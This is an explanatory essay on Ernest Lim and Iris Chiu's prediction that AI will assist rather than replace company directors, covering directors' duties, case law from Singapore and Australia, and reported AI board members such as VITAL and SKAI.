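# Ernest Lim on whether AI can assist or replace company directors

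## Lim's work on AI and what company directors do

Ernest Lim is a professor of private law at the National University of Singapore (NUS) who writes on company law and artificial intelligence. In *Technology vs Ideology* (2021), he and Iris H-Y Chiu, who teaches company law and financial regulation at University College London, argue that company directors will adopt AI to make the board's decisions more efficient and effective, but that AI is unlikely to replace directors fully in the foreseeable future.

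Lim came to AI from company law. He practised for three years at the law firm Davis Polk & Wardwell, in New York and Hong Kong, then taught at the University of Hong Kong and moved to NUS in 2017. Simester (2026) reports in *Letter from the Dean* that Lim became a co-director of NUS's Centre for Technology, Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & the Law in July 2025 and the first holder of the Chan Sek Keong Professorship in Private Law that November.

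Lim wrote about directors' duties well before he wrote about AI. His CV lists a 2013 article on directors' fiduciary duties (the duties of loyalty owed by someone who manages another's affairs), a 2017 article on the disconnect between those duties and accountability, and a 2018 article on how far judges should intervene in directors' decision-making. His first book, *A Case for Shareholders' Fiduciary Duties in Common Law Asia* (2019), extended the subject to shareholders. He has also written repeatedly on attribution, the rules that determine when a person's acts or knowledge count as the company's own. Those rules become hard to apply when a machine, rather than a person, has made the decision.

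### What a board does and what directors owe

A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, but it needs people to decide what it will do. Shareholders usually elect a board of directors, which has the legal power to direct the company's business and supervise its managers. In most large companies the board picks the chief executive, settles strategy, approves the annual accounts and votes on transactions big enough to change the company, such as a takeover. Managers run the business between board meetings. At a shipping line, for example, managers choose routes, hire crews and negotiate fuel prices, while the board decides whether to order ten new ships.

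In practice, the roles of director and manager overlap, because chief executives often sit on the board as executive directors. Non-executive directors hold no management post. They may meet only every month or two, and most of what they know about the company comes from papers written by its managers. This dependence is one reason AI might appeal to a board, since software that analyses the company's data could give directors a second view of the company.

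The law does not expect less of directors because they rely on managers. In *ASIC v Bekier*, a case brought by Australia's corporate regulator, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court described an irreducible minimum. Every director must "take reasonable steps to place themselves in a position to guide and monitor" management, according to Lawyers Weekly's *AI regulation lag no excuse for directors, Chief Justice says*.

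That minimum is part of the duty of care, which requires a director to act with reasonable care, skill and diligence. British law holds directors to the standard of a reasonably diligent person in the same post, and to a higher standard if they have special knowledge, so an accountant on the board has to read the accounts as an accountant would.

A Singapore case shows the limits of the duty. Goh Jin Hian, a former non-executive director of Inter-Pacific Petroleum, won an appeal in 2025 over his liability for failing to act. In *Goh Jin Hian judgment clarifies scope of directors' duties*, Chakraborty (2025) summarises the ruling as requiring a director to be a "sentinel", not a "sleuth". Directors must keep watch and respond to signs of trouble, but they need not hunt for wrongdoing that nothing points to. The law firm Kennedys writes in *Directors' duties in the digital age* that the case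 matters because it clarifies how far a director has to understand and supervise the company's affairs.

The duty of good faith requires directors to act honestly in what they believe to be the company's interests. Courts mainly ask what the director actually believed, and they do not replace the director's decision with a better one. A director who honestly backs a foolish merger without reading the papers may therefore breach the duty of care without breaching the duty of good faith.

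Self-dealing is the clearest way for a director to fail to act in good faith. Tan (2025), in *Directors Who Betray Their Companies Will Pay a High Price*, describes a Singapore director who diverted business deals to himself. The High Court treated this as a breach of the obligation of loyalty, which includes good faith, and called that obligation an "inflexible one that persists even after the director's resignation". Negotiating the deals carefully is no defence to such a breach.

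Company law allows directors to use other people's work because no board can do everything itself, but it matters whether they rely on others or delegate to them. Directors rely on others when they use their information or advice but make the decision themselves, as when they read a valuer's report before voting on a sale. They delegate when they hand over a task or a decision, such as by telling the finance director to negotiate a loan of up to $50 million, and they must then supervise it. Directors still owe a duty of care in both cases. Justice Lee held in *Bekier* that non-executive directors cannot substitute management's advice "for their own attention and examination of an important matter" that belongs to the board.

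All of this is general company law, not unique to Lim. His publication list includes no article devoted to how the duties of care and good faith apply, case by case, to a director who relies on AI. Other writers and judges have done most of that analysis.

### Advice, supervised decisions and a seat on the board

How AI affects these duties depends on how much of the decision it takes over. If the shipping line's directors read a program's five-year forecast of freight demand before voting on the new ships, the program informs their decision and they rely on it. If the company lets a program reprice cargo space every hour and buy fuel by itself, while managers check the results and can switch it off, the program takes decisions under supervision, which is much closer to delegation. The company might also give a program a seat on the board and count its vote on the ships. That program would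 be an AI director, meaning an AI system that holds a board seat or takes the decisions of someone who does.

Below board level, companies were moving from advice towards automated decisions some years ago. Chiu and Lim (2021), in *Managing Corporations' Risk in Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, give examples of both. The chipmaker Intel used to have analysts search by hand for companies that might become customers. It then trained a system on millions of pieces of text from the web, which found new and better leads faster. People still decided whom to approach. In a hypothetical case from IBM, equipment in car showrooms records how long customers linger in certain areas, and the data trigger production or restocking without a manager's involvement. Both examples concern sales and supply, which managers ordinarily handle, so they are weak evidence of what would happen in a boardroom.

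There is less evidence about directors themselves, and it is more recent. In a 2026 speech published by the Singapore Judiciary, Singapore's Chief Justice said he expected directors to depend increasingly on AI tools, and perhaps to consider delegating some work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The speech cites a 2025 survey in which 94% of chief executives felt that AI could give better counsel than a human board member. The survey records the opinions of executives, whom boards supervise, and does not show that AI's advice is better.

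In 2025 Kazakhstan appointed an AI as an independent voting member of the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, according to the International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members*.

A program's move from advising to deciding is harder to see than a grant of voting rights, because it can happen without any change to the software. If the shipping line's directors adopt every forecast without question, the program has in effect made the decision, even though the minutes record a vote by humans.

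### Where Lim sets out his views

Lim gives his views on AI and companies in three texts. Two are articles he wrote with Chiu, so the claims in them are Chiu's as well as his.

The prediction about directors comes from *Technology vs Ideology*, an article by Chiu and Lim in the *Berkeley Business Law Journal*. The article is about "CorpTech", a term the legal scholars Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche use for technologies that companies use to manage their own affairs, such as AI and distributed ledgers (shared records synchronised across many computers). Chiu and Lim offer a theory of how far these technologies will change corporate governance, the system by which companies are run and held to account. They base it on the interests of shareholders, directors and managers as well as on the technology.

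*Managing Corporations' Risk in Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, in the *Washington University Global Studies Law Review*, advises companies that use machine learning (ML) rather than those that build it. ML is AI that derives its outputs from patterns in data rather than from fixed commands. Chiu and Lim see its unpredictable results as the main danger, even if it works well most of the time. Those results may expose a company to claims from people it has harmed, trouble with regulators, damage to its reputation, or losses in its own operations. Chiu and Lim's remedy begins with boards and senior managers, who should take the strategic decisions about ML and keep its use under review. Board Agenda's *Rise of the machines requires a stakeholder approach from boards* (2021) presented the argument to directors and highlighted the complaint that companies were keener to adopt ML than to manage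 its risks.

This advice assumes that humans will still run the board. Chiu and Lim briefly answer the objection that humans might not, saying that humans would have to make any decision to replace humans, and that they have institutional and moral reasons not to. To support the claim about institutional and moral reasons, they cite *Technology vs Ideology* alongside work by other scholars. So the risk article repeats the prediction that humans will stay in charge more than it adds new evidence for it.

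In 2021 Chiu and Lim described general AI, meaning systems with something like a person's many-sided reasoning, as still "rudimentary". Chatbots built on large language models had not yet reached the wider public. An argument based only on the technology's limits would have dated quickly, but one about who holds power in a company can remain relevant as software changes.

The third text, which Lim wrote alone, is *Law by Algorithm* (Lim, 2023), a review of the book of that name by the legal scholars Horst Eidenmüller and Gerhard Wagner. Lim doubts the case for giving AI systems legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights, owe duties, own property and be sued in one's own name. Lim also distinguishes AI that assists in settling disputes from AI that replaces the person who settles them. The review does not deal with boards as such, but this distinction is much the same as the one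 between AI that assists directors and AI that replaces them.

A fourth text, the chapter *Corporate Law, Corporate Governance and AI: Are We Ready for Robots in the Boardroom?* (2024), is by Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, but is easy to mistake for Lim's. It appears in *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Lim edited with Phillip Morgan of the University of York, and the publisher's page for the chapter shows the two editors' names where a reader would look for the author's.

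The evidence that Ahern wrote the chapter is very strong. Lim and Morgan credit it to her in a footnote to *Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, their introduction to the handbook. Wong (2024) also credits her in a review of *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, and mentions her discussion of "robo-directors". Trinity's repository lists the chapter under an earlier title, Ahern's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Corporate Law and Corporate Governance* (2022). The only part of the handbook that Lim lists as his own on his CV is the introduction. The chapter's argument about AI on boards is therefore Ahern's, and Lim did not commit himself to it by editing the chapter.

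Lim has written much about AI since 2021, but little of it concerns directors. His CV lists 2022 articles on commercial liability for AI and on how companies should report on its fairness, and two forthcoming articles on principles for judges' use of AI and on the Chinese state's relations with private AI developers. His recent lectures include a 2025 keynote at a symposium on automated contracting and talks at AI and law conferences at Harvard and Emory. *Ernest Lim*, his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is a faculty associate, lists two current projects: a comparison of how courts in different legal systems use AI, and a theory of what he calls "AI diminishment harm". No later article on his CV addresses whether AI will replace directors, so the 2021 prediction is his most recent published position on the question.

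## Why Chiu and Lim expect AI to assist boards, not replace them

Chiu and Lim base their prediction more on who holds power in a company than on what AI can do. They expect shareholders, directors and managers to resist AI that would take decisions away from them.

### Three levels of change

In their summary of *Technology vs Ideology* for the Oxford Business Law Blog, Chiu and Lim sort technology's possible effects on companies into three levels, which they call "incremental/facilitative", "radical/disruptive" and "fundamental/structural". Incremental technology makes existing decision-making more efficient. Change at the two higher levels could strip the people now in charge of their power.

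The shipping line whose board must decide on ten new ships can illustrate the levels, though these examples are not Chiu and Lim's:

- Incremental/facilitative: a program condenses 600 pages of board papers and tests the managers' forecast of freight demand. The directors read the results and vote.
- Radical/disruptive: the company lets a program buy and sell ships within an annual budget. The board still meets, but it has given up one of its biggest decisions.
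- Fundamental/structural: the company has no human directors. A program sets the strategy, hires contractors and pays dividends, and the shareholders have no board to elect.

Legal scholars call a company like the last one "self-driving". Chiu and Lim doubt that such companies will become a "mainstream economic phenomenon".

### From power to prediction

Chiu and Lim start from theories of why institutions change, then ask what drives change in company law. Their answer centres on shareholders, directors and managers, whose roles depend on the economic system and on who owns the shares. For example, a founder with 60% of the votes can usually replace the board at will, while ten thousand small shareholders rarely act together.

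These groups help shape the rules that govern them. Chiu and Lim expect them to "mobilize old ideology with technological spins", that is, to defend familiar beliefs about companies in the language of new technology. For example, investors who have long believed that a board's job is to raise the share price might press for software that scores every proposal by its likely effect on that price.

Chiu and Lim predict that directors and shareholders will adopt AI that improves board meetings and shareholders' general meetings, because it takes no power from them, but are unlikely to back changes that would reduce their power. They reason in the same way about distributed ledgers, which could in principle let people deal with each other without intermediaries. Chiu and Lim expect those who run companies to adopt the ledgers on their own terms.

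The words "fully" and "foreseeable future" make the prediction cautious. AI boards would have to spread among ordinary companies to refute it, and a single AI director would not be enough.

Chiu and Lim's prediction that AI will assist boards, not replace them, is separate from the claims that AI can't direct a company and that it would be wrong to let it, though people often confuse them. Directors could keep out a program that makes better decisions than they do, or adopt a poor one that suits them. Moral objections matter to the prediction only if they change what people in power do.

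### Hickman and Petrin's objection

Much of the advice on corporate AI, including Chiu and Lim's, tells boards to supervise how the company uses it. Eleanore Hickman and Martin Petrin, two company law scholars, questioned whether that advice can assume a human board. In *Managing Corporations' Risk*, Chiu and Lim report Hickman and Petrin's point that companies were starting to give machine learning systems votes on boards, or at least to have them analyse information for directors. If that continues, AI may also do the supervising. But the article's only cited evidence of voting is a 2014 news story about a venture capital firm.

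Chiu and Lim reply that humans would have to choose to replace humans. They draw on Simon Chesterman, Lim's colleague at NUS, who rejects the idea that technology develops on a fixed course that society has to follow. The people choosing whether to replace humans would also consider the social and institutional setting of that choice.

This shows that replacement is not inevitable, but people could still choose it, as they did when they replaced lift operators with buttons. The lift operators had little say in that choice, whereas directors have a great deal of say in how their company is run. The reply is therefore convincing only when combined with the argument about power.

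### Who chooses the software

Enriques and Zetzsche (2020), in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, also expect boards to survive, but they worry that whoever selects or controls a company's technology may have a conflict of interest. Suppliers design software to please whoever buys it, and in most companies the head of IT reports to the chief executive or the finance chief. A program that advises the board on executives' pay may therefore suit the executives who picked it, even though the board is supposed to check on them.

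Part of Chiu and Lim's case is that AI learns from past data, which often cannot show whether a board should enter a new market or keep its chief executive. They also doubt that software could handle a political crisis like the one at Wells Fargo, the American bank that opened about 3.5 million accounts without its customers' knowledge and had to answer to Congress. But they accept that AI should be compared with fallible human boards, and they make an exception for breakthroughs that displace human judgment entirely. Better AI could thus overturn their argument about AI's abilities, but the conflict of interest would remain as long as a human still chose the AI.

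Enriques and Zetzsche's argument complicates Chiu and Lim's three levels. A program that only summarises board papers belongs at the lowest level, yet it can shift power from directors to managers if managers decide what it leaves out. Chourasia (2026) reports in *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty* that Hanneke Faber, chief executive of the electronics maker Logitech, has advocated adding an AI agent to her board. Enriques and Zetzsche would want to know who would choose that agent.

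A chief executive could also use AI to avoid consulting the board. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) presents an economic model in which a chief executive has an AI agent and must decide whether to handle a problem alone or with the board's help. If the agent's advice is good enough, the chief executive has less reason to ask the directors. The paper cites survey evidence that top executives' adoption of AI rose by more than 50% in 2025, and that chief executives used it more often than other executives.

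### AI systems in the boardroom

Several organisations have announced AI members of boards or committees since 2014. These cases would be stronger evidence against Chiu and Lim's prediction if the systems made decisions than if they only gave advice.

The earliest well-known case is VITAL, which the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced as a board member in May 2014. VITAL analysed possible investments to spot overhyped ones. The International Bar Association writes that it earned voting rights on investment decisions, but Enriques and Zetzsche call its position only "sort of" a board seat and suggest that the title may have been a publicity stunt. INSEAD Knowledge's *How forward-thinking boards are using AI* describes an early boardroom algorithm, apparently VITAL, as "really just a faster data analyst" whose recommendations human directors weighed. Even if the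 International Bar Association's account is right, VITAL voted only on investments, not on everything a board decides.

Abu Dhabi has two more recent examples. In early 2024 the International Holding Company appointed an AI called Aiden Insight to its board as a non-voting observer, according to the International Bar Association. Later that year Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chief executive of the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, announced that an AI would join its investment committee. He described it as a consultative co-pilot, "not in decision-making for the time being", according to The National's *Mubadala to have an AI member on its investment committee in 2025* (2024).

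Mubadala then expanded the AI's role. Committee members and the teams pitching investments to them both use the co-pilot directly, Al Mubarak said in The Circuit's *Mubadala's Khaldoon Al Mubarak touts fund's 'AI copilot' at conference in Pittsburgh*. The fund later built "digital twins" that imitate the questions its committee members would ask, and began work on an agent to argue the opposite case. The AI member's role was still consultative at that point, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Accelerates AI Strategy with Major Economic Ramifications*.

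Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank, began using a "board bot" in 2026. According to Retail Banker International, directors and executives use it to review confidential papers, prepare for meetings and check their decisions for bias. Nicola Putland, the bank's corporate governance director, told the publication that Lloyds was trialling AI tools to help it "better prepare for discussions". Pippa Begg, who runs the firm that supplies the bot, said that giving AI a formal vote would be a "dangerous leap". Begg's warning carries some weight because a supplier might be expected to favour a bigger role for its product. Chourasia states that the bot has no legal vote.

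Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further by giving its AI board member what it called "voting rights" in its announcement, *First in the Region* (2025). The system, SKAI, analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It later took part in a board meeting on the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

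SKAI is the clearest exception to the pattern of AI systems advising boards without voting, but its one vote can change the outcome only when the other directors are closely divided. The prime minister chaired that meeting, so the government had not given SKAI control of the fund. Fergana News asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt.

These cases fit Chiu and Lim's prediction, since the organisations were much more willing to take AI's advice than to give it a vote. But they do not show that Chiu and Lim have the right explanation. Boards might also withhold votes because they distrust the software, or because the law in many countries requires human directors. And a few well-publicised cases do not show what most boards do. When INSEAD researchers interviewed more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads at large companies in mid-2024, very few had made AI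 part of their board work.

### Would an AI board do better?

Executives say they rate AI's advice highly, but that doesn't mean they want AI to have a vote on the board. The survey of chief executives that Singapore's Chief Justice cited asked only whether AI could give better counsel than "at least one" member of their board, according to the abstract of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*. A chief executive with nine excellent directors and one poor one could agree. In another survey, by SAP, a business software company that sells AI products, about 74% of executives had more confidence in AI's business advice than in advice from colleagues or friends, the International Bar Association reports.

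*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* also reports a comparison in which researchers at the business school INSEAD and at the Wharton School's Mack Institute had human and AI boards discuss the same business case. The AI board was a simulation in which several AI agents followed standard board procedure, responded to one another and kept a structured memory of the discussion.

Stern (2026) reports in *Aye, robot* that six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots had the same agenda in the study. Independent human experts and AI assessors then rated each board on eight criteria, including the quality of its decision, its use of facts, how fair and inclusive its process was, and whether the decision could be put into practice.

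The AI board did better on almost every measure. Both sets of assessors found that the humans went back and forth over their options without settling on a clear strategy. The humans also made little use of the papers they had received beforehand, while the AI board cited figures from them and set out next steps. The AI board did worse on the informal and interpersonal parts of governance, such as building trust.

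One AI board on one case is a small sample, and the assessors judged a discussion and a plan, not the decision's results. An earlier experiment measured results in a simulated car industry. AI models beat human participants on profit and market share but performed poorly when events were unpredictable, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024).

Neither result settles whether AI will assist boards or replace them. The boardroom experiment compared human boards with AI boards, but did not test a human board that used AI. Much of the AI board's advantage came from reading the papers closely and using the numbers, tasks that directors could give to an assistant. The researchers concluded that AI boards will not replace human ones but can help them rehearse discussions and find blind spots. Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD suggested to Stern that AI could summarise board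 papers, work out alternative scenarios, or tell the chair when one director has talked for too long. The most ambitious suggestion was an AI agent that joins the discussion as a "quasi" board member.

### Whether the argument survives better AI

Chiu and Lim's description of general AI as "rudimentary" is out of date. In 2021 they cited robots that could not yet hold an interactive conversation, and research showing how hard it was to teach AI a new language. By late 2026 language models converse fluently in many languages, and the AI board showed that they can debate a business decision among themselves. They may surpass people in some specialised work. Retail Banker International reports that Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is believed to be superhuman at finding weaknesses in websites and apps.

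This progress does little to weaken the argument about power as it applies to directors, because better software does not make them more willing to lose their positions.

Chiu and Lim treat shareholders, along with directors and managers, as groups with power to protect, but shareholders would not necessarily lose anything if AI replaced the directors. They could choose the software instead of electing the board, and they would gain if it made the company more profitable. The argument is therefore weakest where one owner controls the company.

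Competition could then spread the change. A family that owned one of the shipping line's rivals might dismiss the board and let an AI make the board's decisions. If the rival became cheaper to run and won customers, the shipping line's shareholders would have a reason to copy it. If they were too scattered to act, a buyer could take over the company and replace the board. Nothing like this has happened in the cases above, and for now competition seems more likely to make boards use AI than to get them replaced.

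Owners would also have reasons not to replace directors with AI. Valery Yakubovich, who led the Wharton side of the board experiment, told Stern that one mistake by an AI can escalate exponentially, so companies need people in the right places to catch it. Angie Low, a finance professor, says in Nanyang Business School's *What if AI sits on the board of directors?* (2026) that managers take bold risks only if they trust the board to be understanding when a sensible risk goes wrong. She doubts that they would trust an AI in that way.

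Low also suspects that if a human director opposes the chief executive's plan and the board's AI supports it, the other directors may increasingly side with the AI. The argument about power does not rule this out, because directors have good reason to protect their seats but not necessarily to keep exercising their own judgment. A director who always follows the AI keeps the seat and the fee and does less work. Chiu and Lim could be right that humans will stay on boards even if those humans decide less and less.

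## When directors rely on AI or delegate decisions to it

Directors who remain on the board but follow an AI on every vote may breach their duties, because the law governs how they reach a decision as well as who votes for it. Suppose the shipping line is considering buying a ferry company for $300 million. An AI system analyses ten years of the ferry company's records, forecasts that passenger numbers will rise, and recommends the purchase. The directors may use the recommendation, but they need to check it and make up their own minds.

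### Why Chiu and Lim want human review

ML is unpredictable partly because of the data it learns from. Drawing on research into risk management at banks, Chiu and Lim note that data about risk often describe the past. The data may cover "known risks" and "known unknowns" but often miss "unknown unknowns". For the ferry company, a rise in fuel prices is a known risk and the result of a pending lawsuit is a known unknown. In 2019, a pandemic that emptied the ferries would have been an unknown unknown. Chiu and Lim doubt that systems trained to predict consumer demand can withstand a shock like Covid-19. They see a similar weakness in systems that detect money laundering, because criminals change their methods.

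People fail to foresee pandemics too, and Chiu and Lim accept that ML might avoid mistakes that tired or careless people make with large amounts of data. But human review can be useful even if people are worse forecasters, because they may know something that the data leave out. If the government has just announced a bridge along the ferry company's busiest route, for example, a director who reads the news would know about it even though it doesn't appear in ten years of passenger records.

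Chiu and Lim want boards to decide on ML and keep it under review, even when it is used to oversee risk across the business. They don't want reliance on ML to leave a "gap of discretionary oversight and review". ML can therefore assist a board by producing forecasts, but the board would be abdicating its role if it also left the system to judge whether those forecasts are sound, because nobody would then be in a position to notice errors in them.

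The review has to be more than a formality, however. In *Corporate Counsel*, Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon (2026), cited a survey of nearly 50,000 workers in which 46% critically evaluated AI outputs only "rarely or sometimes". He also warned of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output because it looks polished or because nobody understands how the machine produced it. The survey was not specifically about directors, but they may well have the same habit, since they have little time and receive polished papers.

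Chiu and Lim are giving governance advice here, and whether a board breaks the law by ignoring it depends on the directors' duties.

### What the duty of care requires directors to know

The Singapore ruling that directors are sentinels, not sleuths, concerned Goh Jin Hian, a director of Inter-Pacific Petroleum. The company supplied fuel to ships and traded cargoes of fuel oil, but Goh did not know about the cargo trading, which brought in about half its revenue. Others at the company used sham cargo trades to draw about US$146 million from its banks, and the company could not repay the money. In a later interview with the liquidators' predecessors, Goh recalled telling the police that "we don't do cargo".

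A High Court judge ordered Goh Jin Hian, a director, to pay for the whole loss. In *Goh Jin Hian v Inter-Pacific Petroleum Pte Ltd (in liquidation)* (2025), the Appellate Division of the High Court of Singapore agreed that his ignorance of the cargo business breached his duty of care. Goh did not dispute that such ignorance, if proved, would be a breach. But the court rejected the claim that he had missed three warning signs. One alleged sign was a letter he had signed asking a customer to confirm a debt of US$132 million. The debt was large, but the letter showed it as within the normal 60 days for payment. The auditor had found nothing wrong, and the court saw no reason to think Goh would have done better.

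The law firm Kennedys applies the case to AI and concludes that directors need to know how the company uses AI and take reasonable steps to understand its risks and limits, but do not need technical expertise. A director of the shipping line would be in a weak position without knowing that the passenger forecast came from an AI system, but would not have to understand the system's code if they knew this and knew what data it used.

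How much the directors should check depends on the facts. Suppose the finance director has compared the system's forecasts for 30 earlier acquisitions with what happened afterwards, and an outside specialist has found no serious fault. Directors who read those results and question the main assumptions have probably met the duty of care, even if the purchase turns out badly. If nobody has tested the system, spending $300 million on its forecast alone would be hard to defend, and the board needs other grounds for the purchase, such as an independent valuation.

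Good test results do not excuse directors who ignore a warning sign. *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 lecture by Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, quotes Justice Lee's summary of the Australian rule in *Bekier*. Directors may rely on managers' information without verifying it, unless they know, or with ordinary care should know, facts that make reliance unreasonable. They must inquire if something makes them suspicious. A director who has read about the bridge and sees that the forecast still rises every year knows facts that make reliance unreasonable.

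To recover a loss from a director, a company must prove that the director's breach caused it. Goh won his appeal because the company had not proved what he would have done if he had known about the cargo business, or how that would have exposed the fraud and prevented the loss. The shipping line would face the same burden. With the bridge, it could argue that one question at the meeting would have revealed the mistake and that the board would then have voted no. If the forecast was wrong for a reason no test would have found, the shipping line would struggle to show that more careful directors would have avoided the loss. The less anyone can find out about how a system fails, the harder it may be to recover money from directors who trusted it carelessly.

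### Why the belief must be the director's own

*Sentinels, not Sleuths*, a summary of Goh's case by the Singapore Courts, confirms that the duty of good faith depends on what the director believed. But a court can test a claimed belief. In discussing the related duty to consider creditors when a company is in financial trouble, the Appellate Division explained that a court may ask whether a director could reasonably have held the view on the information available, but does not ask whether the view was right.

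Courts hold back so that directors can manage companies efficiently. Lim (2018), in *Judicial Intervention in Directors’ Decision-Making Process*, describes the standard by which judges review decisions as one way to control directors' powers without impeding that efficiency. He was writing about section 172 of the UK Companies Act 2006, the British version of this duty.

Directors can form an honest belief with the help of an AI system, just as they can with a banker's help. They might decide that the ferry company is worth buying because the forecast is encouraging and the ferry terminals would be useful to the shipping line. But the system's recommendation cannot replace that belief, because the duty requires the directors to consider what is good for the company.

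Directors who approve the purchase without considering it are not necessarily dishonest, because they may sincerely think that the system is usually right. But that belief has little bearing on whether this company should buy this ferry business. A claim for lack of care would usually be easier to prove than one for bad faith. The case for bad faith is much stronger against a director who doubts the forecast but votes yes because a bigger company will pay bigger bonuses, and good test results for the system would not help that director.

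Other rules forbid directors to give up their judgment. British law expressly requires them to exercise independent judgment. Australian law has no direct equivalent, but Bell explains that directors there must give adequate consideration to a decision and keep their discretion. He cites an English judgment which held that a director must not be "dominated, bamboozled or manipulated" by a fellow director into abandoning responsibility altogether. He suggests that AI's apparent self-confidence could have a similar effect.

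Directors who follow AI blindly may also lose the protection of Australia's business judgment rule, which is a defence to claims that they made a business decision without due care. To use it, they must have acted in good faith for a proper purpose, had no material personal interest in the matter, informed themselves as far as they reasonably believed appropriate, and rationally believed that the decision was in the company's best interests. That belief must rest on some reasoning, even if the reasoning is not convincing. Bell considers it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopted an AI's recommendation could use the defence. A director who can explain why the terminals are worth having meets the rationality test far more easily than one who can only report that the system scored the purchase at 87 out of 100.

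### Whether an AI system is someone directors may rely on

Legislation in both Singapore and Australia protects directors who rely on others, but the wording assumes that the others are people. Section 157C of the Companies Act 1967, published by Singapore Statutes Online, lets directors rely on information or professional advice from three groups:

- employees whom they believe, on reasonable grounds, to be reliable and competent in the matter;
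- professional advisers or experts, on matters that the directors reasonably believe to be within their competence;
- other directors, or committees on which the director did not serve, within their designated authority.

The director must act in good faith, make proper inquiry when the circumstances call for it, and have no knowledge that the reliance is unwarranted.

Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act has a similar list but also requires directors to make an "independent assessment of the information or advice", taking account of the company's complexity and their own knowledge of the company. If they do, a court will treat their reliance as reasonable unless someone proves otherwise.

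An AI system is not an employee or a director. Bell reads the Australian section as requiring an expert to be a person and the advice to come from that person, so an AI system would not qualify as an expert even if it had more information about ferries than any consultant. Singapore's section also refers to "persons", so the same reading seems likely there. Bell gave his view in a lecture, so it does not bind any court.

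Someone who does qualify can still use AI. If the shipping line's finance director runs the system, checks its inputs and gives the board a signed report, the directors can say that they relied on a competent employee. Bell suggests that they may also need to believe the employee is competent to use AI responsibly. If a director instead asks a public chatbot about the ferry company the night before the meeting, neither section clearly applies, because no employee or expert supplied the answer. The director can lawfully read the answer, but loses the statutory protection and has to show ordinary care.

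Even with the finance director's report, directors may struggle to meet the Australian requirement of independent assessment. Bell asks how they can assess advice if they cannot know the data or reasoning behind it. They can partly do so by testing the conclusion without reconstructing the reasoning. The shipping line's board could compare the forecast with a separate valuation, ask what would make it wrong, and check whether it allows for the bridge. Directors cannot directly observe a human valuer's reasoning either, although they can question the valuer and hold the firm responsible for its answers.

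For any of this to work, directors have to know when AI has shaped their board papers. Bell suggests that boards require managers to disclose whether they used AI, how they obtained and verified its output, and whether they consider that output reliable.

### Letting the system decide

In another version of the example, the directors authorise the system to choose and complete purchases of up to $300 million. A year later, it buys the ferry company overnight without the directors voting on it.

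Australian law lets directors delegate their powers to a committee, another director, an employee or "any other person", unless the company's constitution provides otherwise. Bell concludes that they cannot delegate to AI, because an AI system is not a person under the Act. So the shipping line's directors could not defend the purchase by arguing that the system was their delegate.

Directors could delegate to the head of acquisitions, who then uses the AI system. Under section 190, directors are responsible for what a delegate does as if they had done it themselves, unless they meet two conditions. They must have believed on reasonable grounds, at all times, that the delegate would act in line with directors' duties and the company's constitution. They must also have believed, in good faith, on reasonable grounds and after any inquiry the circumstances called for, that the delegate was reliable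 and competent.

Bell asks whether the delegate must be competent at the task, at using AI, or both. He also asks whether the arrangement is in substance a forbidden delegation to AI if the delegate simply lets AI do the task. He leaves both questions open. A head of acquisitions who tests each recommendation and rejects some looks like a genuine delegate, much more so than one who has never overruled the system. Bell adds that directors would have to justify their trust in light of AI's known faults, including its tendency to invent facts and to agree with its user, and that whether they could do so would depend on the decision and the quality of the system.

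Automation also changes what the duty of care applies to. Chiu and Lim make this point about self-driving cars. If a person only monitors the road and takes over when needed, the duty would apply to the monitoring, not the driving. They were discussing a company's liability to people it injures, but the reasoning carries over to boards. The court would examine how the directors set up and supervised the system. The directors would have a better case if they had tested it on small purchases, arranged for someone to look for events such as the new bridge, and kept the power to stop a deal. Even with those safeguards, few boards could justify automating a $300 million purchase, because a vote takes so little effort relative to the amount at stake.

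The duty of good faith is harder to apply. The Appellate Division held that the duty to consider creditors applies only to a director who has exercised discretion over the transaction, and Goh had not authorised the fraudulent borrowing. If courts extend that reasoning to the general duty of good faith, they would look at what the shipping line's directors believed when they switched the system on, because the directors never considered the ferry company itself. Courts would then have to rely mainly on the duty of care to police automated decisions.

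### Proposals for new duties

Some academics think the existing duties are not enough. Menon reports an argument that the European Union's AI Act lays the groundwork for two new ones. "AI due care" would require directors to understand the technology and oversee it according to values such as explainability. "AI loyalty oversight" would require them to make sure AI systems stay aligned with the company's interests and have no built-in partiality. Menon endorses neither duty and says reasonable people may disagree about whether they are needed.

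For the ferry purchase, the first would add little to what a careful director must already do. The second would address Enriques and Zetzsche's worry about who selects a company's software, for example if the chief executive who wants the deal also chose the system.

Other scholars argue that directors may breach the duty of care by refusing to use AI. Andrew Godwin, a legal scholar, makes this case in China Business Law Journal's *AI and directors' duties* by comparing AI with hedging, the use of financial contracts to limit losses when prices move. In *Brane v Roth*, an Indiana appeal court found that a grain co-operative's directors had breached their duty of care because they had not learned what hedging could do for the business or supervised the manager in charge of it. Godwin argues that a new technique can become so clearly the prudent way to do something that directors have to consider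 it.

Bell describes similar arguments by others. Patrick O'Malley expects that directors' ability to use the business judgment rule will increasingly depend on whether they used all the AI tools that could have added value. Florian Möslein thinks the duty to act on an informed basis may become a duty to obtain AI's predictions. Natania Locke and Helen Bird see directors caught "between a rock and a hard place", since a director who refuses AI to protect independent judgment may fail to act in the company's best interests.

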